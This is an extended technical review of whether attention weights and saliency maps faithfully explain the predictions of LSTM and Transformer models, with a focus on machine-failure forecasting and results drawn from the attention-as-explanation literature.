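Their other complaints about LIME are stronger. The quality of the explanation depended heavily on the number of slices, which they had to find by trial and error. Every slice had the same length, however long the spike was. Using few slices made the highlighted portions too coarse to be useful, while using many produced more fragments than even an expert could follow. These are good practical reasons to drop LIME for this data. The sensitivity to the number of slices is also a reason to doubt LIME's faithfulness, since cutting the curve differently does not change the classifier. LIME may have overrated the early jumps because altering the highest spikes changes the input the most.

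Even so, the researchers rejected a method partly because it conflicted with their view that recent events matter. They then built that view into the replacement, so the new table was unlikely to conflict with it.

### The last ten cycles of an engine

Abdullah's engine model has no age factor, so the highest weight could in principle fall on any of the 30 cycles. In all five heatmaps, the weights are concentrated on the last five to ten cycles. Abdullah concludes that the attention mechanism has correctly identified closeness to failure as the main signal. However, the test engines' histories stop at varying distances from failure, so an engine may break down right after the last cycle in its heatmap or run for many more. The bright cells are always at the end of the window, whether or not the engine is close to failure.

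Late readings may get high weights because they are the most informative. The model has to estimate how many cycles remain when the window ends, and these readings give the most current evidence of wear. Alternatively, the late hidden states may get high weights because they already summarize the earlier ones.

The network processes the window in both directions. The forward half has processed all of it by cycle 30 and the backward half by cycle 1, so if a complete summary were enough to produce a high weight, the first cells should be bright too. They are dark, which slightly favours the view that late readings are informative. But each half probably retains most about the cycles it processed last, so the two summaries are not equivalent. A better test would replace the readings from the first 20 cycles with readings from a healthy period and leave the last ten unchanged. If the forecast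 changed much while the weights stayed concentrated at the end, the late hidden states must have contained information from earlier cycles.

It is also unclear how much the attention layer contributes to the forecast. In Abdullah's comparison, a plain bidirectional LSTM has a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 16.3 cycles, compared with 17.5 for the attention model. The discussion section gives 19.3 for the attention model without explaining the difference. Abdullah attributes the attention model's larger error to the training rule, which penalizes overestimates more heavily. This may be right, but nothing in the comparison suggests that the attention layer improved the forecasts.

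### Importance that fades with distance

An engineer who doubts a heatmap might compare it with another method. A common choice is gradient-based importance, or saliency, which measures how much the output would change if an input value changed slightly. In a recurrent network, this method has a recency problem of its own. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, traced it to the chain rule. The effect of an input at step t on an output at the final step T is

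∂y/∂xₜ = (∂y/∂h_T) × (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁) × … × (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) × (∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

Every step between t and T multiplies the effect of the input at t by another factor. In an LSTM, this factor depends mainly on the forget gate, which lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old memory remains. If each factor is 0.9, an input 10 steps back keeps 35% of its effect and one 30 steps back keeps 4%. Das and colleagues likewise describe the standard LSTM as structurally biased towards exponential forgetting.

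Ismail and colleagues tested this on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each example had 100 features over 100 time steps, all random noise except for one block. They raised the values in the block for one class and lowered them for the other. They scored how well the saliency map matched the block, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Position of the block | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: match | LSTM with attention: accuracy | LSTM with attention: match |
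|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.048 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.048 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.045 |

When the block was in the middle, the plain LSTM classified almost every example correctly, so it must have used the block. The saliency map missed the block completely and was therefore unfaithful. When the block came early, the LSTM was close to guessing, so a map with no early importance fairly described a network that had not learned the early signal. An engineer could not tell from the maps which one was unfaithful.

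The researchers found the same bias in networks trained on brain scans. The networks had to recognize which task a person was performing from a scan that covered the task and the rest period after it. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the inputs in the top tenth of the LSTM's saliency map came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%.

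If a plain LSTM's saliency map and an attention heatmap both mark the last steps as most important, the agreement is therefore weak confirmation. The results for the LSTM with attention are more encouraging for Abdullah's model, which also applies attention to hidden states. Matches for the LSTM with attention were low, but about equally low for early, middle and late blocks, so this kind of network does not have to favour the end of the window. But Ismail and colleagues measured gradients, and the attention weights could behave differently.

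### The same profile for every machine

Even if the network discovered from the data that the last ten cycles are the most informative, that would be a fact about engines in general. An engineer looking at one engine's heatmap wants to know why this engine is failing and another is not. If both heatmaps are bright in the same place, they show nothing specific to either engine. The network can still tell the engines apart because it multiplies the same weights by different hidden states, but the heatmap leaves the hidden states out.

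Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) measured how uniform such profiles can be in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*. Their Transformer imitates a slow simulation of nuclear accidents, and they examined its weights in 42 scenarios. In the typical scenario, the self-attention weights peaked on the most recent time step in 95% of the predictions, and no scenario was below 90%. The peak was larger when conditions in the plant were changing quickly. A second set of weights, which feeds directly into the forecast, followed events a little better. Its correlation with the speed of change in the plant was positive in 38 of the 42 scenarios, though the median was only 0.27. In the scenario with the largest error, the model put none of this weight on the safety-system or operator action that had pushed the accident outside its usual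 range. Jeong and colleagues present these results as description, not as proof of how the model works.

Profiles can also share a shape but differ in degree. *RETAIN*, the heart-failure model, has since been applied to kidney disease. *No Black Box Anymore* (2025) compares *RETAIN*'s average weights for patients who progressed to kidney failure and patients who did not. Across all patients, the weights were moderate in the first visit period, low in the middle and highest at the end. The late rise was steeper among those who progressed. This difference is informative, but a doctor who saw only one patient's curve would mostly see the shared shape.

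A display could correct for this by subtracting the average profile. The compressor's oil-pressure event has a weight of 0.665. If the last event before a forecast has an average weight of 0.64 across all compressors, only 0.025 is specific to this one. Developers can also report how closely individual profiles follow the average. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) does this for electricity forecasts and reports a mean correlation of 0.83.

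### Controls that would separate the two

Neither Giurgiu and Schumann nor Abdullah report a test that separates discovery from assumption, but several are possible.

The simplest test is to give every machine the same fixed recency profile, such as the average one, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy stays the same, the differences between machines' weights did not help the forecast, and an engineer has little reason to interpret them. For the storage predictor, the researchers could also replace the sigmoid with a separate, freely adjustable factor for each day. If older events still ended up with lower factors, the decline would come from the data.

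Hegazy and colleagues made a related check on their Transformer. One version has a built-in preference for recent steps, which multiplies each step's unnormalized weight by 1/t, where t is its distance in time, so a step ten units back keeps a tenth of its weight. After training on weather data, they removed this factor and examined the remaining weights. In the first layer these hardly depended on age, but in the last layer they strongly favored recent steps. Training had reinforced the built-in preference there, though it could have cancelled it. This is fairly good evidence that recent weather is informative, although a network trained without the factor might have learned something else.

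Another control is to move an event in time and leave everything else unchanged. Bai and colleagues invented a patient with a high-cholesterol diagnosis from ten days ago and a breast-cancer diagnosis whose date they varied from 11 to 160 days ago. When the cancer diagnosis was less than 60 days old, the model confidently predicted a hospital admission for cancer. When it was more than 80 days old, the model confidently predicted an admission for circulatory disease. The test shows that the prediction depends on timing, but not that the model learned this from data, since a hard-coded decline in the weight of older events could cause the same switch. The test is more useful for a model like Abdullah's. If someone moves a disturbance in the sensor readings from cycle 25 to cycle 10 and the bright cells stay at the end, those cells mark a position in the window rather than the disturbance.

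Synthetic data with an early signal, like the blocks of Ismail and colleagues, comes closest to answering this question. A developer could generate machine histories in which an event in the first few days determines whether the machine fails and everything later is noise, then train the same kind of network on them. If the network predicts well and puts its weights on the early event, it can learn to weight early signals, which makes it more credible that late weights on real machines were learned from the data. If it predicts well but the weights stay late, the hidden states are carrying the signal forward, and the heatmap doesn't show when the signal occurred. If it does no better than chance, it cannot use early events of this kind, so low early weights on a real machine are no evidence that its early events were harmless.

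## Does the prediction depend on the events with high weights?

Suppose a compressor has two events on record, and its failure score is the sum of each event's weight times its value. Low oil pressure has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.2, and high vibration has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. Oil pressure then adds 0.18 to the score and vibration adds 0.50. Removing the oil-pressure term would change the score only about a third as much as removing the vibration term, even though the display would mark oil pressure much darker.

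Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also often give a lot of attention to a few image patches that contribute little. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, defines "attention sinks" by this mismatch. In one group of models, according to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), the sinks took 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the length of the output vector. In Gemma-4, which has a different attention layout, the sinks had values of ordinary size and supplied most of the output. A heatmap of the weights cannot show whether the sinks supply little of the output or most of it.

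*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed displaying the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. That would fix the problem in the two-event example, but length leaves out direction. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sinks are short and also point against those of the other words, so sinks can suppress part of what those words contribute.

### Do the weights agree with other measures?

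The dispute over attention as explanation began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer on its hidden states, trained on tasks such as rating film reviews, answering questions about news articles and detecting a diabetes diagnosis in hospital discharge summaries.

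They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, which measures how much deleting a word changes the prediction. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. At a τ of 0.4, two rankings agree on 70% of the pairs. The ranges below cover the two classes of each task.

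| Task | LSTM: weights and gradients | LSTM: weights and leave-one-out | Averaging model: weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

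The averaging model in the last column has no recurrent network. It represents each word separately and takes the weighted average. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so in this model the gradient for word t is

∂ŷ/∂xₜ ∝ αₜ (θ · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

where θ contains the weights of the output layer. The attention weight αₜ is itself a factor in the gradient, which builds in some agreement. In the LSTM, every hidden state can depend on every word, and the gradient becomes

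∂ŷ/∂xₜ ∝ Σₛ αₛ (θ · ∂hₛ/∂xₜ)

A word at a position with a tiny weight can therefore still influence the prediction through highly weighted hidden states elsewhere in the text. Leave-one-out, which lets the weights change, shows the same contrast. Its agreement with the weights was on average about 0.375 higher for the averaging model than for the LSTM.

Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is more or less arbitrary, and this lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem but point out that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. They leave open whether the rankings agree on the few most important words, which would matter to an engineer who mostly looks at the darkest marks.

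Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts a later objection by Neely and colleagues that a test of agreement assumes one of the measures is nearly right. Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. If attention and gradients disagree, at least one of them ranks the words wrongly, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients as the truth.

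### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test their other requirement, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights and kept the trained network and its hidden states fixed. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the output was 0.01 and the word "waste" stood out in the heatmap. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

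For each text, they also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence near the maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was".

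The recurrent network probably explains much of why shuffling the attention weights changes the prediction so little. In the extreme case, it has copied the same information into every hidden state, so any weighted average of the states is the same vector. The final sigmoid also hides some of the change when the prediction is near 0 or 1. Before the sigmoid, a move from 0.010 to 0.016 is about as large as a move from 0.50 to 0.62. A shuffle that barely changes a confident prediction about a film review could therefore set off or cancel an alarm in a failure predictor whose threshold is near the middle of the scale.

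The one clear exception was when the model detected diabetes. In those cases, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the discharge summary are decisive, so the prediction changes sharply when attention moves away from them. For patients without diabetes, the search easily found very different weights that preserved the prediction.

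### Hospital notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) used notes from hospital stays to predict later events such as readmission and death, which is closer to failure prediction than detecting a diagnosis in a summary. Agreement between weights and gradients was again low for the LSTM (0.24 to 0.49) and higher for the averaging model (0.55 to 0.89).

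They added a substitution test, for which they trained a logistic regression, a linear model that ignores word order and gives each word one fixed coefficient. They then turned the sizes of those coefficients into attention weights and used them in the trained LSTM in place of its own. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

| Task | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | Same LSTM, substituted weights | Logistic regression |
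|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Death within one year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 25 medical conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Adding attention clearly helped the LSTM, but the particular weights it learned mattered much less. Weights from another model did nearly as well on most tasks, even though they often differed considerably from the learned ones. The knee and hip test sets had only 48 and 75 patients with complications, so small differences in performance there mean little. A network can therefore benefit from an attention layer without depending on the exact weights in its heatmap.

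Someone building a failure predictor could also train the LSTM with the substituted weights from the start. When Jain and colleagues did this, it performed about as well as with learned attention. A developer can at least explain to an engineer that an event has a high weight because its type had a large coefficient in a linear model. But the LSTM still mixes the events before the weights apply, and the coefficients lose their signs. The logistic regression has neither problem and did about as well as either LSTM.

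### Erasing items from the top down

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer, which is a lower standard than correctly ranking the original words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one and reran the final layer. The rescaling keeps the weighted sum from shrinking to a size that the final layer was not trained on.

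Rescaling makes a large difference in the compressor example. Without the oil-pressure event, vibration inherits the full weight and the failure score jumps from 0.68 to 5. Without vibration, it drops only to 0.2. By this test oil pressure is the more important event, the reverse of the earlier ranking, and its presence was holding the score down. In general, if S is the original score and vᵢ is the score that item i would give on its own, removing item i changes a linear score by

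αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) × (S − vᵢ)

The first factor is 9 for a weight of 0.9 and 0.11 for a weight of 0.1. Both tests are valid, but dropping a term measures what the event added to this particular sum, while rescaling imitates a log in which the event never happened. The erasure test favors highly weighted events, so passing it is weaker evidence than it seems that the prediction depends on them, and failing it is stronger evidence that the prediction doesn't.

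The results for single items were mildly favourable. Erasing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, but many of the differences were close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. In the models with recurrent encoders over sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84 to 90% of cases. Serrano and Smith note that this may be benign, because several sentences of a question may each reveal that it is about sport, and the model can then reach the same class without any one of them.

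They then removed items in order of weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed, and did the same in order of gradient. If the weights rank items well, a few removals should be enough. But in every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. With recurrent encoders over whole texts, they often had to remove a large share of several hundred words, including many with very small weights, before the prediction changed.

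The number of removals needed depended mostly on the encoder. It was lower for models that mixed each word only with its near neighbours, and far lower for models with no encoder. In the models with no encoder, ranking words by attention generally worked as well as ranking them by gradients, or better, although ranking them by the product of the two often worked better still.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results of Jain and Wallace convincing but objected to the adversarial ones. The adversarial weights were inserted by hand, separately for each text, rather than computed by parts of a network that had been trained together with the rest of the model. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation. The film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the model condenses each review into a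 single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights produce the same number.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several checks, one of which is to retrain the network with equal weights on all hidden states. This lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of two news tasks. The paper dropped both news tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

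Another check was to train the same model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already differed widely between these copies, so finding different weights through adversarial training is weaker evidence against attention than it seemed. The variation is still a problem for engineers, because two equally good copies of a failure predictor might give high weights to different events for the same healthy machine.

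Their main experiment replaced hand-inserted weights with a trained adversary. They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention away, with the loss

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures the difference in predictions, the second measures the difference in weights, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Such adversaries classified about as well as the original models, even though their weights diverged from the originals' by 0.41 to 0.51 on average. But moving the weights further usually made the predictions agree somewhat less, and the weights can move considerably less freely than the text-by-text search had suggested.

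Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the weights to guide a simple model that processes each word by itself. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model. These are the F1 scores:

| Task | Equal weights | Weights the simple model learned | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
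| Sentences from film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on every task, while the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks. The diabetes comparison is a little unfair, because the adversary's own F1 score there was only 0.690. Still, the learned weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task.

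That information is about the data, though. A word can be a good sign of diabetes, and useful to any model, without having influenced this LSTM's prediction for this patient. In the compressor example, the guided model gives evidence about what tends to precede failures, but much less about what the alarm depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the existence of adversarial weights should make anyone seeking a single faithful explanation in the weights cautious. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. The claims that hold up from the two papers are compatible. In these recurrent models, learned weights are informative, but a heatmap does not establish why the model made a given prediction.

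*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that the formal case against attention as explanation is mistaken. They isolate an "efficient" part of the attention matrix that they say has a causal role in the output. If they are right, that is a reason to display this part instead of the raw weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes the stricter view that nobody can establish what a model uses by examining its weights without intervening in it. This standard is now common, and most of the newer work intervenes.

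### Process logs

Event logs resemble the compressor's timeline more than film reviews do. In *Attention Please* (2024), Käppel, Ackermann and colleagues studied a Transformer that predicts the next activity in a business process from the activities so far. They used eight real logs, including help-desk tickets and hospital sepsis cases, with an average of 4 to 20 events per case. After two preliminary experiments, they concluded that attention scores are a reliable basis for explanations.

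One experiment compared normally trained models with models whose attention parameters were frozen at uniform values during training. Predictions changed noticeably on most logs, which was taken as a sign that attention matters. But the experiment froze all four attention matrices, including the two that determine what information each event passes on and how the heads' outputs combine. The check it followed, by Wiegreffe and Pinter, replaced only the attention weights. The predictions may therefore have changed because information was lost rather than because the weights changed.

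In the other experiment, Käppel and colleagues removed one event at a time in two ways. They either replaced the event in the input with a padding symbol or left it there and set its rows and columns in the attention matrices to zero. Because the two predictions were usually almost the same, Käppel and colleagues inferred that particular attention values are relevant and can serve as explanations.

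This inference goes too far. The experiment shows that an event influences the prediction through the attention matrix, so removing it there has about the same effect as deleting it from the log. But the experiment sets an event's weight to zero whether it was 0.02 or 0.6, and it doesn't rank events by weight or test whether those with higher weights matter more.

Another problem is that Käppel and colleagues compared the two altered predictions with each other, not with the original. If the model does not use an event, neither alteration changes the prediction, and this counts as agreement in the experiment. This may have happened often. In their later evaluation, they observe that changing the input hardly affected the prediction, because the model had mostly learned the most frequent paths through each process.

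Better evidence comes from a measure they call correctness. They masked activities one at a time, recorded how much the model's prediction changed, and correlated these changes with the importance scores from their explainer. Their simpler explainer, which adds up attention over heads and over altered versions of the case, had an average correlation of 0.70. The correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 across seven of the logs, and they could not compute it for the eighth. Their more elaborate explainer averaged 0.60, but it uses masking to build its scores, so its agreement with a masking test is partly built in. The 0.70 is respectable for attention on event logs, but it applies to a summary over many altered inputs, not to a heatmap of one input. The model also received only activity names, without times or measurements.

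### Routes around the attention layer

Even accurate attention weights reflect only the information that passes through the attention layer. *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer* (2026) presents a model for event logs that also uses context, such as the attributes of each event. Across four data sets, fields that carried more information about the next activity tended to receive more attention, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.63. But the most informative field, the name of the current activity, received less attention than chance because the model also receives it outside the attention layer. An analyst who treated the weights as measures of importance would therefore rank the best predictor near the bottom.

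A model for intensive care shows the same thing with numbers. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, forecast a patient's next measurements from the latest reading and recent trend of each variable. Attention applies directly to these readings, with no recurrent network before it, so the design should be favourable to explanation. The final forecast is

forecast = latest reading + correction from recent values + correction from trends

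and attention only affects the two corrections. For one patient, the model forecast a lactate level of 21.33 from a latest reading of 16.96, with corrections of 4.13 and 0.24. Lactate's own reading thus supplied about four fifths of the forecast without passing through attention. In the list of weights, lactate came second with 0.17, behind bicarbonate with 0.22.

Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the weights with the erasure method of Serrano and Smith. Removing the three variables with the highest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, and removing the three with the lowest changed it by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful. The first result is good evidence that the forecasts depend on the highly weighted variables as a group. The contrast between the two results is weak evidence, because the factor αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) is close to zero for a tiny weight, whatever the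 variable contains. A comparison with three random variables, or with the top three by gradient, would have been more informative. Joshi and Hauskrecht also measured the change in error rather than the change in the forecast, and a forecast can change without becoming less accurate.

Different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines such measures, including comprehensiveness, which is high if removing the highlighted inputs changes the prediction, and sufficiency, which is good if keeping only those inputs preserves the prediction.

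Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favor different explanations. In an invented example, a compressor alarm goes off if vibration and temperature are both high, or if oil pressure is low and motor current is high, and all four events have occurred. One explanation highlights vibration and temperature. Keeping only those two events preserves the alarm, but removing them does not stop it because the other pair remains. Another explanation highlights vibration and oil pressure. Removing those two events stops the alarm, but keeping only them does not preserve it. The first explanation is better by sufficiency and the second by comprehensiveness. An engineer can learn one complete reason for the alarm from the first, and one set of changes that would silence it from the second.

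### Which results apply to failure predictors?

Akamatsu and Yamanaka point out that much of the original debate concerned language tasks and recurrent networks in particular. The results apply to predicting machine failures to the extent that the network has the same structure.

Abdullah's engine model has the structure that did worst, with attention applied to the hidden states of a bidirectional LSTM, as in Jain and Wallace's main model. Neighbouring cycles of an engine also resemble each other more than neighbouring words do, so moving weight from one to the next would probably change the estimate even less. Shuffling the weights would test this guess. Because the model estimates a number of cycles rather than a class, the test would need a threshold, such as a change of more than five cycles.

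The storage predictor applies attention to separate event types, as do the models without encoders in which Serrano and Smith found attention to be a fairly good guide. But those models passed the weighted sum straight to the classifier, while the storage predictor passes it to an LSTM, so their finding does not extend to its forecasts. RETAIN, the heart-failure model, avoids both this problem and the one in the two-event example.

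For Transformers, the process-log results are the closest evidence, though a deeper model adds the problem of mixing between layers. Attention sinks may also affect machine data. *FLUID* (2026) describes how early observations in an irregular time series can accumulate attention regardless of their relevance, because softmax weights must sum to one, and shows an example from a bearing. A dark mark at the start of a timeline could therefore be an artefact, as could one at the end.

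The diabetes exception may be the most useful result for maintenance. Some alarms probably depend on one or two decisive events, such as a rare trouble code that almost always precedes a breakdown. The prediction should then change sharply when attention moves away from the code, and an engineer can place some trust in a high weight on it. A forecast that a machine will stay healthy usually doesn't depend on any such event. If the text results carry over, many different heatmaps would fit that forecast equally well, so the one on the screen would be weak evidence of what the forecast depends on.

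## What do tests on sensor and forecasting models show?

A sensor reading is located by both its time and its sensor, whereas a word in a hospital note has a single position. A heatmap of machine data has to get both the time and the sensor right. If a compressor has 20 sensors, an engineer can't tell from a bright column at day 13 which part to open. Much of the trouble researchers have found in sensor heatmaps comes from the sensor dimension.

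### The right time, the wrong sensor

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) was the first large test of this kind. It used 70 artificial data sets, each with 50 sensors and 50 time steps. Most followed the design of the group's 2019 study, with a block of informative cells hidden in background noise, so the researchers knew exactly where the signal was. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and Transformers, and applied ten feature attribution methods, which did not include attention weights, to models with an accuracy above 95%.

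The methods usually found the right time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to nearly every sensor, including those that contained only noise. For the LSTM, masking the cells with the highest scores did not clearly reduce accuracy faster than masking random cells. The methods with the steepest drops in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep drop did not reliably indicate a good map.

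Researchers can know where the signal is without knowing which parts of it the network used. In some data sets more than a third of all cells were informative, and a network could classify the examples from a fraction of them. A map that misses part of the informative block may therefore still show correctly what the network used, but a map that highlights noise is probably wrong, because an accurate network is unlikely to depend on noise.

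Ismail and colleagues found that the saliency maps improved when they treated the same series as an image and used an image network. They concluded that the methods confuse the time and sensor dimensions, but left the mathematical reason open. To reduce the confusion, they scored the time steps first and then the sensors within the high-scoring steps. With plain gradients and a block that moved from example to example, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.225 to 0.335, where 1 is perfect. *TempShap* (2026), which introduces a newer attribution method, still cites the 2020 result as a reason not to rely on saliency maps for time series.

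### Deleting the top fifth of an engine's heatmap

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested attention weights on data from C-MAPSS, the simulated jet engines. They trained small networks to predict remaining useful life from the last 30 cycles. On the simplest subset, the LSTM and the Transformer were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 15.5 and 16.1 cycles. They made heatmaps for the LSTM with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the input moves from all zeros to its actual values, and with occlusion, which sets small patches to zero and records how the forecast changes. For the Transformer, they used attention weights.

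Each heatmap was evaluated with two tests. A deletion test sets the highest-ranked cells to zero and measures how far the forecast moves, which should be a long way if the map is faithful. An insertion test starts from a window of zeros, restores only the highest-ranked cells, and measures how far the forecast still is from the original. For a faithful map, that distance should be small. The results below are averages over 40 engines, with forecast changes in cycles.

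| Heatmap | Network | Change after deleting top 20% | Distance left after inserting top 20% | Stability under noise | Agreement between two trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | LSTM | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.981 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | LSTM | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.980 | 0.56 |
| Attention | Transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.982 | not reported |

Inserting the top 20% of cells into an empty window gives the same input as deleting the bottom 80%, so the two columns can be compared directly. For Integrated Gradients, deleting the highest-ranked fifth of the cells moved the forecast three times as far as deleting all the others. For attention, deleting the highest-ranked fifth moved the forecast by 12.6 cycles, while deleting the rest moved it by 39.1, about three times as far. If every cell mattered equally and the effects added up, deleting any fifth of the cells would move the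 forecast a quarter as far as deleting the rest, or about 10 cycles. Real effects don't add up exactly, but by this rough calculation the attention map was only a little better than an arbitrary choice of cells.

The comparison has several confounds, most obviously that the attention map came from a different network, which might react less to missing data. A weaker reaction is unlikely, because in the insertion test the Transformer's forecast was off by 39 cycles when most of its input was missing.

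A more serious confound is the shape of the attention map. It has one weight per cycle, which Nguyen and colleagues copied to all the sensors, so the top 20% of its cells are six complete cycles out of 30. Neighbouring cycles of an engine are similar, so the Transformer could probably infer the state of wear from the remaining 24. Integrated Gradients scores each sensor separately, so its top 20% could cover the most informative sensors throughout the window, and deleting those leaves much less to infer from. A fairer test, which the study does not include, would add up each cycle's Integrated Gradients scores over all sensors and delete the six highest-scoring cycles, using the same Transformer.

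The deletion test also favored the two better maps, because it sets cells to zero and both methods, unlike attention, use zeros to compute their scores. Occlusion ranks cells by how the model's output changes when they are set to zero, and Integrated Gradients uses a window of zeros as its starting point.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or occlusion for reports to maintenance engineers, with the deletion curve printed beside the heatmap. They write that the heatmap is not a diagnosis if deleting 20% of the cells barely changes the forecast. They would allow attention weights to be plotted over time, but never used to single out a sensor.

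The paper also reports the test on two harder subsets, in which the engines fly under six different operating conditions. Deleting the top 20% as ranked by Integrated Gradients moved the LSTM's forecast by 42 cycles on one subset and 35 on the other. With occlusion's ranking, the forecast moved by 61 and 52 cycles. The paper describes these figures as far above those for attention, but attention was not tested on these subsets, so the results add little to the comparison between attention and the other two methods.

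### A comparison with random deletions

The jet-engine study has no random control, so it can't show whether attention beats chance. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, included one. They worked with MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model, and ranked the 128 most recent readings by importance for a forecast of the next 72 steps. They replaced the top-ranked readings with the average of the data. A forecast step passed if it changed by more than a set amount, and clearly more than after the removal of random or bottom-ranked readings. These are the percentages of steps that passed:

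| Data | Random ranking | Attention | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 |
| Influenza-like illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 |

Attention was slightly worse than a random ranking on two data sets, slightly better on one, and better than Integrated Gradients on the weather data. It did worse on a second measure. On three of the four data sets, including the weather data, removing the readings with the lowest attention changed the forecast more than removing those with the highest.

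These numbers should be read with some caution because Li and colleagues do not specify which attention layers they used or how they turned the weights into a ranking of readings, and a different choice could give different results. They also don't give the thresholds for a pass. Attention was a baseline for their own method, which matched or beat all the others on three of the data sets, and baselines in such papers rarely get much tuning. Still, the result points in the same direction as the jet-engine study, and it doesn't rely on comparing maps from different networks. Developers may keep showing attention weights because they are quick to obtain. Reading them off took at most a tenth of a second, while Integrated Gradients took between 52 and 259 seconds.

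### Stable under noise, less stable under retraining

Developers sometimes defend a heatmap by showing that it is stable. Nguyen and colleagues tested stability by adding random noise to each window, with a standard deviation 5% of the sensor's, and recomputing the map. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 0.98 for all three methods.

Noise stability therefore did not distinguish maps whose top cells moved the forecast by 36 cycles from one whose top cells moved it by 13. This isn't surprising, since a fixed picture that ignored the engine would be perfectly stable. High stability gives very little reason to trust a heatmap, though low stability would be a good reason to distrust one, because sensors always have some noise.

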